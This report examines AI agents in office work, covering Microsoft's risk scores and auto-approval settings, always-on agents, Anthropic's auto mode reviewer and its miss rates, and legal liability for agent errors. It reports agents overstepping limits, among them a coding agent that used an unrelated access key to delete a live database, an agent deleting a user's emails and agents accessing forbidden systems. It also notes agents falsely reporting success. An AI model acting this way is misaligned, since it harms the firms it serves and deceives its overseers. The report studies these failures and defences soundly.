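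In October 2026, Microsoft announced that it would combine such signals into a single risk score for each agent, updated as the agent works. The score rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. If an invoice agent that normally opens twenty ledger accounts a day started opening hundreds of personnel files, the system might first limit it to read-only access. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists other responses, including restricting the agent's data and network connections, ending temporary access early and holding larger actions for a person to approve. At the highest risk, the system isolates or stops the agent. A related control grants access for one task and withdraws it when the task ends.

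Gradual restrictions make sense because risk scores will produce false alarms. If two of 1,000 agents do something dangerous in a given month, and the system catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about twelve alarms, ten of them false. Shutting down ten harmless agents at month-end would cause trouble, while making them read-only for an hour might not. However, a read-only agent can still leak data if it has a way to send it out, as the ReLeak attacks on Copilot showed. For suspected theft, cutting off the agent's access to the data or the network would be a better first step than stopping its edits.

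These controls were in private preview in October, according to a GeekWire report cited by Digital Matters. The risk score moved to a wider preview on 17 November, so firms have had less than three weeks to learn how often it is right.

The way the score works also limits what it can detect. A member of staff explained on a Microsoft event page (Perina, 2026) that one of the underlying tools compares an agent's activity with the organisation's rules and with normal behaviour. An agent that has used the wrong definition of "overdue" since its first day would therefore look normal.

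When an agent has its own identity, administrators can use Microsoft's controls to restrict it if it is risky, without locking out the employee it works for. That should make them quicker to act, because blocking an agent that uses the employee's account may also stop the employee's work.

### What firms get if they change nothing

Many firms keep the settings they start with.

| Setting | Default |
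|---|---|
| Cowork | Unavailable until an administrator sets up billing |
| Cowork's use of the browser | Off at the June 2026 release |
| Who may use agents and connectors in Microsoft 365 | All users |
| Connector tools that read | Allowed without asking |
| Connector tools that write or delete | Ask first, but each user can choose "Always allow" |
| Gemini Enterprise agents | Allowed, and able to request any Workspace data |
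| Actions by new Workspace Studio flows | Attributed to the flow, with the owner's name visible |

These defaults are fairly cautious about changes but much less cautious about how many people and how much data the agents can reach. Vendors can also change the defaults without anyone at the firm making a decision. itelio's *Agent Builder capabilities update*, another copy of a Microsoft notice, explains that new agents made with Microsoft's simplest building tool would have their capabilities switched on from late August 2026, while existing agents would keep their old settings.

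### Firms without an IT department

The October risk controls require Microsoft 365 E7, which costs $99 per user per month, or the Agent 365 add-on with a Microsoft security product. For a firm of twelve people, E7 would cost $14,256 a year. Digital Matters expects most small charities to go without the controls this year. It recommends starting with the basic register of agents in Agent 365, which Microsoft includes in its cheaper Business plans.

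Google charges extra for some protections too. The AI control center is available only on the Enterprise Standard and Plus plans, and smaller business plans lack the data-loss rules for flows. But even the Business Starter plan includes limited privileges for new flows and better logs, and it lets administrators require confirmation before data leaves the firm. For a small firm that mainly wants to prevent bad emails to customers, the confirmation requirement may be more useful than a risk score.

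A firm that buys a licence for administrators' controls still needs someone to use them. In a small firm, that may be the owner, an outside technician who visits once a month, or the clerk. In an afternoon, and without a special licence, that person can disconnect unused services, remove deletion rights from ordinary accounts in the accounting system, and ask staff to set any "Always allow" choices back to "Needs approval". Checking which shared folders are open to everyone takes longer, but it also protects the firm from curious employees and stolen passwords.

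### Unapproved agents

Staff sometimes connect agents that their employer hasn't approved. An employee might install one on a laptop and sign it in to the company mailbox, which gives it the same access as an approved agent without any of the firm's controls.

Surveys suggest that the use of unapproved agents is common, but Microsoft paid for two of the best-known surveys, and it sells both an approved alternative and software for finding unapproved agents. Microsoft wrote in its *Cyber Pulse* report (2026) that 29% of employees had used unapproved agents for work. The figure came from Hypothesis Group's survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, so it may reflect what they believed about their colleagues. In a 2025 British survey for Microsoft, Censuswide asked employees directly, and 71% said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Most such tools only answer questions,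 so the share who have given an agent access to company systems is probably much lower.

Approved agents also do more than companies intend. Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals for SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, and 80% said their company's agents had taken unintended actions. The most common, reported by 39%, was accessing systems the agents weren't supposed to. The survey didn't establish how serious these cases were.

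Microsoft says its Shadow AI page finds local agents on Windows computers and helps administrators block them. The first agent it covered was OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. By October 2026, Microsoft's tools could recognise 60 kinds of agent, though support for Apple computers was still in preview. Microsoft also planned a function that would stop coding agents when they behave maliciously (Microsoft, 2026).

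These controls don't detect an agent on an employee's home computer that the firm doesn't manage. An administrator can reduce that risk by requiring approval before an outside application connects to a company account. Microsoft gives approved products from other suppliers information about a file's label but doesn't force them to follow it while they run, so those products also need care.

Google's security team shares OpenAI's worry that strict limits drive staff to unsupervised tools, according to Law. A firm that offers a reasonably capable agent with limited access can at least see what the agent does.

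### Should safety rest on administrators?

Microsoft increasingly argues that firms should put safeguards outside both the model and the user's control. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in October that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents the company's new controls as a way to contain agents much as firms contain risky employees.

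The case for administrators' controls is strong for access. A clerk can't be expected to know which of 20,000 unrestricted files an agent might find, but an administrator can restrict them. Withholding a permission from the agent also protects clerks who approve everything, without adding time to each action.

But these controls can all work as intended and a customer can still receive a wrong demand. For example, Cowork might email Harlow Ltd to demand €2,400 that Harlow paid the day before. The clerk is allowed to use Cowork, and Cowork is allowed to read the ledger and send email. The address is correct, and the message contains only Harlow's own details, so no data-loss rule applies. The log records a successful task, and the risk score stays low because the agent sends such emails every week.

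An administrator could forbid the agent from emailing customers, but that would block correct emails as well as wrong ones. Blocking only the wrong ones requires facts about the customer that the clerk is more likely to know than the administrator.

The earlier example of a company with 30 wrong proposals a day shows how the two kinds of protection combine. Suppose ten of the proposals exceed what the job requires, and the other twenty are permitted actions with a mistake in them. If administrators' controls stop nine of the ten, 21 errors remain. Without the controls, if staff catch 70% of all errors, nine remain. With both, about six remain. Staff prevent more errors in this invented example, but the nine the controls stop may include the worst ones, such as a deleted ledger or a leaked payroll file.

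Administrators make mistakes too, and theirs affect everyone in the firm. An administrator who misreads a spending policy can give the whole firm an agent it wasn't ready for, whereas a clerk who wrongly approves a reminder upsets one customer. A firm can limit this risk by trying a new setting on a few people first. It should also let clerks, who know the work, help decide which actions the agent never needs.

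## Agents that work while nobody is watching

An approval prompt helps only if somebody is there to read it. An always-on agent works in the background, pursuing standing goals, following a schedule or responding to events, so it may email a customer at two in the morning because of an instruction its user typed months earlier. The user still decides what the agent should do, but makes most of those decisions in advance.

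### Schedules, events and standing goals

The accounts clerk could schedule the invoice job with an instruction such as "Every weekday at 8 a.m., remind customers whose invoices have just become 30 days overdue". This fixes both the task and the time. If the instruction is tied to an event, such as "When a customer emails to say they have paid, check the ledger and reply", any customer who writes about a payment will start the agent, and a stranger whose email looks similar might too. A standing goal, such as "Keep the total overdue below €20,000", also lets the agent choose the method. It might send reminders, offer a discount for prompt payment or put an account on hold, unless the clerk has ruled these out.

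In an ordinary session, the clerk reads the payment reminder to Harlow Ltd before the agent sends it. When the clerk sets up a recurring job, that reminder doesn't exist yet, so the clerk approves a type of action instead. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual actions, so people may review more carefully at this stage. But the approval reflects only what the clerk knew that day. If the finance director phones Harlow in June and allows sixty days to pay, the clerk's instruction from March stays the same. A prompt naming Harlow might have reminded the clerk of the call.

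Errors can also repeat before anyone looks:

wrong emails = wrong emails per run × runs before someone notices

A schedule isn't always worse than a batch, though. Forty reminders a month is about two per working day. If the template contains an old bank account number, a monthly batch sends it to forty customers within minutes, while a daily job sends it to two on the first morning. If one of them phones that afternoon, the clerk can stop the job. If nobody notices for a month, the daily job will also have sent the wrong number to forty customers, and it will keep sending it to more. The schedule therefore helps only if the clerk looks at the early results.

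### Scheduled and event-driven tasks in Cowork

Copilot Cowork runs scheduled tasks through the user's own account. The user describes the task and when to run it, and Cowork asks for approval before activating the schedule, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026). The June version of Microsoft's user guide gave a limit of five scheduled prompts per person and described a page listing past and upcoming runs.

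Even a simple schedule can go wrong. Classmethod's *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork* describes a task set for 08:00 every day whose next run appeared as 17:00 Japanese time. The author could not tell whether this was a general fault. Cowork may have read 08:00 as Coordinated Universal Time, which is nine hours behind Japanese time. In New York, the same error would start an 8 a.m. job at 3 or 4 a.m. An agent that chases unpaid invoices might then run before the day's bank payments reach the ledger and contact customers who had already paid.

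Cowork's permission to act alone depends on how the task starts. Microsoft says that Copilot "may" collect the approvals for a scheduled task when the user creates it, so that later runs can go ahead with nobody present. On the same page, it advises users to monitor tasks closely and pause them if something unexpected happens, which nobody can do for a job that runs at night. Because Microsoft says only "may", it is also unclear which actions will still need approval later. The clerk can find out by watching the first run, but that run tests only one day's invoices.

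The rule is clearer for event-driven tasks, which Braintree, a South African company, dates to July 2026. A user names a trigger, such as a matching email, a Teams message or a mention of their name, and Cowork drafts the automation for approval. According to Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork*, these tasks run with the user's permissions. If a task needs to send a message or change a record in another system, Cowork prepares the action and waits for the user's approval. For example, Cowork can draft a reply to a customer's question overnight for a clerk to read before it is sent.

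Classmethod also found that users can choose whether each scheduled run continues the same conversation or starts a new one. The choice could matter a lot because "Don't ask again" lasts until the conversation ends. If that permission carries over between runs, a clerk who selects it on Monday has approved the emails for every later run. Starting a new conversation each time seems safer. It should also prevent the problem Summer Yue suspected in her inbox, where the agent apparently lost her instruction to wait because the conversation had grown too long.

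### Scout and Autopilot

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft introduced Scout, the first of a category of always-on agents that it calls Autopilots. Scout uses technology from OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Yue's emails, with access controls added by Microsoft. It can arrange meetings across time zones, block out time for upcoming work, prepare meeting materials and point out stalled decisions. Most of these actions are easy to reverse, although meeting invitations reach other people.

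Scout works under its own account in Entra, Microsoft's directory of users, and can reach only the resources the organisation has approved. Sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off", which suggests that each organisation decides whether to require approval. Microsoft released Scout as an experiment for selected customers and members of Frontier. Installing it required setup by an administrator and a licence for GitHub Copilot, a product for programmers, so few accounts clerks are likely to have used it.

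Microsoft brought the idea to office staff with Copilot Autopilot. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) reported its announcement on 25 September as an always-on agent with usage-based billing. Spataro announced on 17 November that Frontier customers were starting to receive it. Setup takes an employee a few minutes. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), the employee names the agent and picks from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps the employee's commitments, colleagues and work patterns, proposes a plan and starts work once the employee approves it.

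From then on, the agent can follow up on conversations, run recurring tasks and pursue projects that last for weeks. It returns to the employee for decisions, such as whether to approve a supplier's purchase order before a deadline. *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft's Ignite conference in which an Autopilot called Sebastian drafted forty replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and queued them for the user to edit. A user with forty finished drafts may still send them without reading them all.

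Autopilot has its own identity. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes what this can involve for a related kind of agent, which companies build themselves on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Such an agent has a mailbox, a Teams account, a manager and a place in the organisation chart, and colleagues write to it as they would to a person. An administrator must consent to the permissions it requests, and every copy made from the same template then receives them.

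Setting up one of these custom agents involves several people. Microsoft's guide to their lifecycle (2026) makes an Azure administrator responsible for the platform, a developer for the design, another administrator for approving it, and a manager for hiring and running each agent. Once an administrator has allowed the personal version, the employee alone approves the plan. This is much more convenient, but nobody else has to check whether the goal makes sense.

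### An expense report, step by step

Microsoft demonstrates Autopilot with an expense report. The table follows the demonstration and adds errors that could plausibly arise at each step.

| Step | What Autopilot does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Finds receipts in the employee's inbox | It includes a private purchase or misses a receipt |
| Compile | Builds an expense report from them | It counts a hotel's booking confirmation and its invoice as two stays |
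| Enter | Opens the expense system in a browser on a remote computer and fills in each line | It picks the wrong currency or category |
| Check | Asks the employee before submitting | The employee agrees without reading |
| Submit | Sends the claim | The claim goes forward with any remaining errors |

The check comes at a good point because the employee can still discard everything without affecting anyone else. The employee also knows how many nights the trip lasted, so a second hotel charge should stand out. And one question about the whole claim is easier to take seriously than separate questions about each line.

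But an administrator can decide whether Autopilot's actions need the employee's approval. Microsoft's list of administrator settings includes who may have an Autopilot, whether it may also run on company devices, and whether its actions "auto-approve". If that last setting covers submission, the claim with the extra hotel stay goes straight to the finance department. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the setting's default or explain whether an administrator can auto-approve some actions and still require approval for others.

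Auto-approval might be sensible for expenses, because many firms have a manager approve each claim before paying it, and the manager may notice an error. With a payment reminder, nobody else at the firm sees it before the customer does. An administrator who has to choose one setting for both should choose the one that suits reminders.

### Google's agent and OpenAI's Dots

Google announced its Gemini agent on 8 October 2026 as a private preview, so for most Workspace customers unattended work still means flows. Flows run under their owner's identity, with limits on what they can reach and send. A firm that joins the preview should ask Google which of these limits also apply to the agent.

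Quickenden compares Autopilot to OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts their user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). An employee can therefore buy an always-on agent without asking anyone at work, but it can reach the company mailbox only if the administrator lets outside applications connect.

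### A second model as the reviewer

If no person is available to check an agent's action, another AI model can check it. Anthropic introduced this for its programming agent in March 2026 and called it auto mode. The reviewing model checks whether an action goes beyond the task, targets systems the reviewer doesn't recognise as trusted, or seems to result from hostile content, according to documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026).

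According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can reverse because they keep a record of every version. The reviewer checks all other actions before they happen. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

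Each check begins with a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the model checks the action again more carefully. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands over to a person. If the agent is running where no one can answer, the system ends the job.

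Anthropic recounts an incident at the company that could easily have happened in an ordinary office. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public website. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Anthropic published error rates for the quick judgment alone and for the full process.

| Test | Error | Quick judgment alone | Full process |
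|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second look makes the reviewer block far fewer safe actions but miss more overeager ones. That is a reasonable trade-off for a programmer who is waiting for the agent to finish. More false alarms could be acceptable when an agent works overnight, because a wrongly blocked reminder can wait until morning. Out of 1,000 safe actions a month, the quick judgment alone would block 85, compared with 4 when the second look is included. At half a minute each, the clerk could clear the 85 in about 43 minutes.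 In return, if the rates held, the reviewer would miss about 7 of every 100 overeager actions instead of 17.

Anthropic also compared auto mode's reviewer with the 1,053 paid testers in the experiment. The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, instead of six.

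Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In a test by the outside firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test shows little about how much the reviewer helped, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test of the reviewer, using synthetic attacks on coding work. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

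### From code to payment reminders

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Office staff who use those apps now depend on auto mode's reviewer, but the published results for that reviewer come from programming.

Some of the reviewer's strengths should carry over to office work. It blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on, and there is no obvious reason why its performance would decline faster when checking emails. Posting a confidential report in public, deleting hundreds of records or requesting far more access than a job needs also looks much the same in an accounts department as in a software team.

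It will probably do worse on errors that look like normal work. One example is the agent's demand that Harlow pay €2,400 it had already paid, which no administrator's control would catch. A reviewer built like Anthropic's would be shown the clerk's instruction to chase overdue invoices and a polite reminder to a customer, which matches that instruction. The payment is recorded in the ledger, which the agent has read but the reviewer hasn't. Giving the reviewer the ledger might help with this error, but Anthropic found that showing its reviewer the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

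Consent is also harder to judge when nobody has just made a request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer is supposed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. That works when a programmer has just typed a specific request, but an always-on agent may have only a broad goal from weeks ago and is meant to choose its own actions. A strict reviewer might block much of its useful work, while a lenient one could read "Keep the total overdue below €20,000" as permission to threaten legal action.

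There are also fewer ways to undo a mistake in office work, so fewer actions can safely skip the review. Anthropic still recommends that people check important changes to live systems themselves, and it doesn't present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. In an accounts department, high-stakes actions include changing a supplier's bank details.

Buyers should also distinguish automated review from auto-approval. Both let an agent act without asking the user, but automated review replaces the user's approval with another check. Microsoft mentions auto-approval in its announcement of Autopilot, but not a second model that would review those actions. A firm should find out which one it is getting before an administrator changes the setting.

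### Who knows what the user wanted

Supporters of more autonomy argue that a person who approves everything isn't protecting anyone. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. This applies even more strongly to unattended work, where prompts that appear overnight go unanswered and pile up until morning. On this view, a firm should set its rules in advance, when people have time to think, and let an automated reviewer, which can't get bored, check individual actions.

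The objection is that the clerk may be the only one who knows what the firm wants, for example that the finance director agreed by phone to give Harlow more time. Anthropic's own results partly support this objection, since the reviewer's most common failure was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user could have clarified with a one-word answer.

Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle which of these views is right, because its testers had no customers and no promises to remember. The results show how badly people perform when all they contribute is attention, but the experiment didn't test how much they help when they know something the software doesn't. That knowledge helps only if people use it, and a clerk who remembers the phone call but clicks "Send" without reading the name protects Harlow no better than a machine would.

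Much of the dispute goes away if the agent prepares the work at night and the clerk decides in the morning what to send. The agent can search the ledger, match the payments and write the reminders, then show the clerk a list of customers before sending anything. Event-driven tasks in Cowork already wait for approval like this, as did Sebastian's queued replies. The automated reviewer can still block actions that nobody should approve, so the clerk has fewer questions to answer and those are more worth asking.

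Sending a payment reminder at 9 a.m. instead of 2 a.m. makes little difference when the customer is already thirty days late. Delay matters more when a customer asks at 7 p.m. whether a delivery will arrive the next morning. An agent can look up the delivery and reply at once, when no clerk is working, and a wrong answer is usually easy to correct. Replies like this are much better candidates for unattended sending than demands for money.

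### Limits on unattended work

A standing task should have an end date so that it doesn't run for long after its instructions become outdated. Suppose the firm changes its payment terms from thirty days to sixty in August. An agent instructed in March will keep chasing customers at thirty days, and its reminders will look as correct as before. If the task expires every three months, the clerk has to reread the instruction before renewing it. People may renew without reading, but four renewals a year are less tiring than eighty approvals in one sitting. The task should also pause when its owner goes on leave and nobody takes over. Otherwise, the agent will send about twenty reminders during a two-week holiday, and nobody will read the replies. The software must notify staff when a task expires, or the firm may find out only when customers stop paying.

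Microsoft lets administrators set spending limits on Cowork for each person or group, which protects the firm from a large bill if an agent gets stuck in a loop. These caps do little to prevent mistakes, because an email with the wrong bank details costs no more to produce than a correct one. A cap can also cause trouble if it stops a job after 22 of 40 reminders, because somebody then has to work out who has already received one.

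Limiting how many actions the agent can take would do more to contain mistakes. If the agent normally sends two reminders a day, the firm could have it stop and ask at ten. An agent that misread "overdue" and selected all 300 customers would then reach only ten. A clerk could easily set this limit, because it requires knowing the job, not the software. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending two wrong reminders on an ordinary day.

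Delayed sending gives the clerk time to notice an error only if the clerk is awake. With an hour's delay, an email written at 2 a.m. goes out at 3 a.m., before the clerk can check it. Holding all overnight emails until 10 a.m. would give the clerk an hour at work to look through them. The firm also has to decide what happens to emails that nobody checks. Routine acknowledgements can go out, but emails involving money or confidential documents should stay unsent.

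Daily summaries are easy to produce, but their value depends on how carefully people read them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent makes the same mistake every working day. If a clerk skims each daily summary and has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, it will last ten working days on average. If the clerk instead checks properly once a week, with an 80% chance of noticing, a mistake that begins just after a check will last a little over six. Reading the daily summary more carefully, with a 30% chance of noticing, would shorten the average to just over three days, which is better than the weekly check. This calculation assumes that each reading gives the clerk an independent chance of noticing. In practice, a clerk who overlooked a line on Monday will probably overlook it again on Tuesday.

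The summary should therefore start with anything unusual, such as a customer the agent has never emailed before or one it skipped. It should draw on the mailbox and the ledger rather than the agent's own account, because agents often report success when they have failed. "Sent 2 reminders, to Harlow Ltd (€2,400) and Brandt GmbH (€310)" gives the clerk names and amounts to recognise, unlike "All reminders completed".

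Undo becomes less useful the longer an error goes unnoticed. Microsoft says Cowork keeps the version history of the Word, Excel and PowerPoint files it edits, so an employee who spots a bad change the next morning can usually restore the previous version. After two weeks, restoring that version would also erase colleagues' later work. Somebody has to pick out the agent's changes by hand instead, which is possible only if the log lists them one by one. If the agent emailed a customer a statement based on the bad figures, the firm also has to write to that customer.

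## Who answers for what an agent does

Writing to a customer to correct an agent's mistake may not settle the matter, because the customer may want the firm to honour what the agent wrote. Suppose the invoice agent is chasing €2,400 from Harlow Ltd and its message includes a line copied from an old email to somebody else: "Pay by Friday and take 20% off." Nobody authorised the discount, but the clerk clicks "Send" without noticing it. Harlow pays €1,920 on Thursday, and the finance director wants the other €480.

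Harlow, the firm, the clerk or the vendor could bear that loss. Courts have ruled on very few comparable cases, and the best-known decisions concern chatbots that gave customers wrong information.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

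In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal held that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

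The decision has limited weight as a precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which decided the case without an oral hearing. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company that provided this evidence might do better. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought the judgment affected only that case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

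It may not help Harlow much either. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, so the chatbot's answer caused a loss. Harlow owed €2,400 before the agent wrote to it, and would still owe that if the agent had never mentioned a discount. A claim like Moffatt's might therefore be worth nothing. Harlow would do better to argue that the firm made a binding promise.

### Later decisions

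A higher court reached a similar result in May 2026. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot described its two managing directors as medical specialists, though neither had completed specialist training. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate text, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes.

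The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all three arguments. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control, and pointed out that the company had easily stopped the false answers afterwards with an extra instruction and a keyword filter. It also held the company responsible for its contractor. The court thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they see machines as less prone to error.

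An employer has similar control over an office agent, since it can tell the agent never to offer discounts. But the Hamm case was about misleading advertising, and the court ordered the company to stop making the claims. It did not have to decide whether a customer can enforce a chatbot's promise. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) says the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

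DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision as of June. That month, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the question as "wide open". However, AB 316, a Californian law of 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

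Courts have begun to rule on AI agents. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order blocking a shopping agent made by Perplexity, but the order didn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake while acting for its user.

### Can Harlow keep the discount?

If an agent offers a customer 20% off without the firm's permission, it has no actual authority to do so, but it may have apparent authority, which depends on what the firm led customers to believe. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply this existing doctrine to chatbots, because the business chooses and supervises the tool and customers can't tell which promises the business has authorised. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) takes the same view, noting that a company is bound by contracts a human agent signs in its name.

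The argument looks stronger for an office agent than for a chatbot. Harlow received an email from the clerk's usual address about a real invoice, and may not have known that software wrote it. Accounts departments do offer discounts for quick payment, so a 20% discount might seem generous but not absurd.

Hinojosa describes a much weaker claim, known only from a social media post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally can't hold the business to it, and someone who has spent an hour persuading a chatbot to raise a discount probably suspects that the offer is a mistake. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is responsible for false statements that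 a user provokes with leading questions.

Harlow did nothing of the kind, but it faces another obstacle in English law. A promise to accept part of an existing debt usually isn't binding unless the customer gives something new in return, and Harlow already had to pay the overdue invoice. Courts can still stop a creditor from going back on such a promise where that would be unfair. The firm might well let Harlow keep the €480 anyway, since a legal argument would cost more.

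Timing can matter more than who wrote the offer. TC Walker Lawyers' *Contracts & Artificial Intelligence* discusses a Canadian car dealership where a human salesperson sent a customer a written offer to buy back a vehicle. The offer was supposed to stay open until 29 May 2026, but the dealership reportedly withdrew it within minutes, before the customer accepted, saying that AI had generated the figure. A court might well find that no contract existed. Similarly, the firm's position is much better if the clerk notices the discount and writes to Harlow on Tuesday morning than if this happens on Thursday.

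### What the clerk risks

Harlow would normally claim against the firm, because the clerk was doing the firm's work. The firm might then give the clerk a warning or try to recover the money from them, though employment law often limits such recovery. German labour courts, for example, generally make employees bear none of the loss for slight negligence, part of it for ordinary negligence, and most or all of it only for gross negligence.

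The chatbot rulings don't address how careless it is to approve an agent's email without reading it. The employer could point out that the preview clearly showed the discount. The clerk could reply that it was the thirtieth prompt of the morning, that the firm had chosen the tool, and that people in experiments miss many such errors. If the ledger and mailbox record only the clerk's name, the clerk may struggle to show that an agent wrote the offer.

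### What the vendor accepts

Harlow has no contract with Microsoft for the agent, so the firm would have to make any contractual claim. Microsoft's *Supplementary terms of service for enterprise apps and agents* place such products under the organisation's own subscription agreement. The commentator Alex Goryachev cites an insurance-industry report that vendors' contracts cap damages at twelve months of fees. Under such a cap, a firm paying $14,256 a year for twelve people could recover €480, but only a small fraction of the cost of a serious leak. It would also have to show that the vendor had broken the contract.

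The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products sold from 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but a firm could not use the rules to recover a lost €480.

Several suppliers may share the blame for a bigger failure. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent had a problem with its login details, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database. One company supplied the agent, another the model and a third the storage, and the key was in a file that the agent could read. Brinsa argues that calling the agent "rogue" does not explain any of these conditions.

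Microsoft's application card for Cowork also limits what customers can expect by excluding uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings, medical decisions and "financial transactions that bypass approval processes". A discount that goes out after the clerk has chosen "Don't ask again" arguably belongs in the last group. If so, using an option that Microsoft itself provides would take an ordinary task outside the product's intended use.

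### Is the clerk the right person to check?

In the card, Microsoft asks employers to make sure users understand that they are responsible for reviewing and approving Cowork's actions. It also warns against overreliance, because mistakes "may be hard to detect". Microsoft therefore makes users responsible for catching mistakes while acknowledging that they may be unable to. The wording doesn't by itself make the clerk liable to Harlow, but an employer could quote it to blame a user for a mistake.

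Vendors can reasonably reply that only the user knows what the user wanted, including whether a discount is genuine. If vendors had to pay for every unwanted sentence in every email, they would charge far more or remove the function. This argument is persuasive for Harlow's discount, because the offer appeared in the preview and the clerk was the right person to question it.

The reply doesn't cover errors that the user can't see, such as attaching a workbook with a hidden sheet of other customers' balances. The vendor decides what the prompt displays, and the employer decides what the agent can open. Both can prevent that leak more easily than the clerk can, so it seems fairer for them to bear more of its cost.

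### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of rules about the competence of people who work with AI. The first, on AI literacy, covers employers generally. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who use AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement in July. Employers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, taking account of employees' knowledge and the context of use, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

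The regulation's preamble says that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. That concern is fair for a firm of twelve people, but a firm could now comply by giving the clerk suitable training without checking whether the clerk can spot an unauthorised discount.

The second set of rules is much more demanding and covers only high-risk systems. Vendors must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The 2026 amendments kept these duties but, for the uses most relevant to offices, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

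Most office work falls outside the Act's high-risk class, which is defined mainly by what a system is used for. Chasing invoices, for example, is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, however much autonomy the agent has.

| Task | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Remind Harlow Ltd about an invoice | No |
| Book interviews with candidates a manager has chosen | Probably not |
| Filter or rank job applications | Yes |
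| Evaluate employees' performance, or help decide on promotion or dismissal | Yes |
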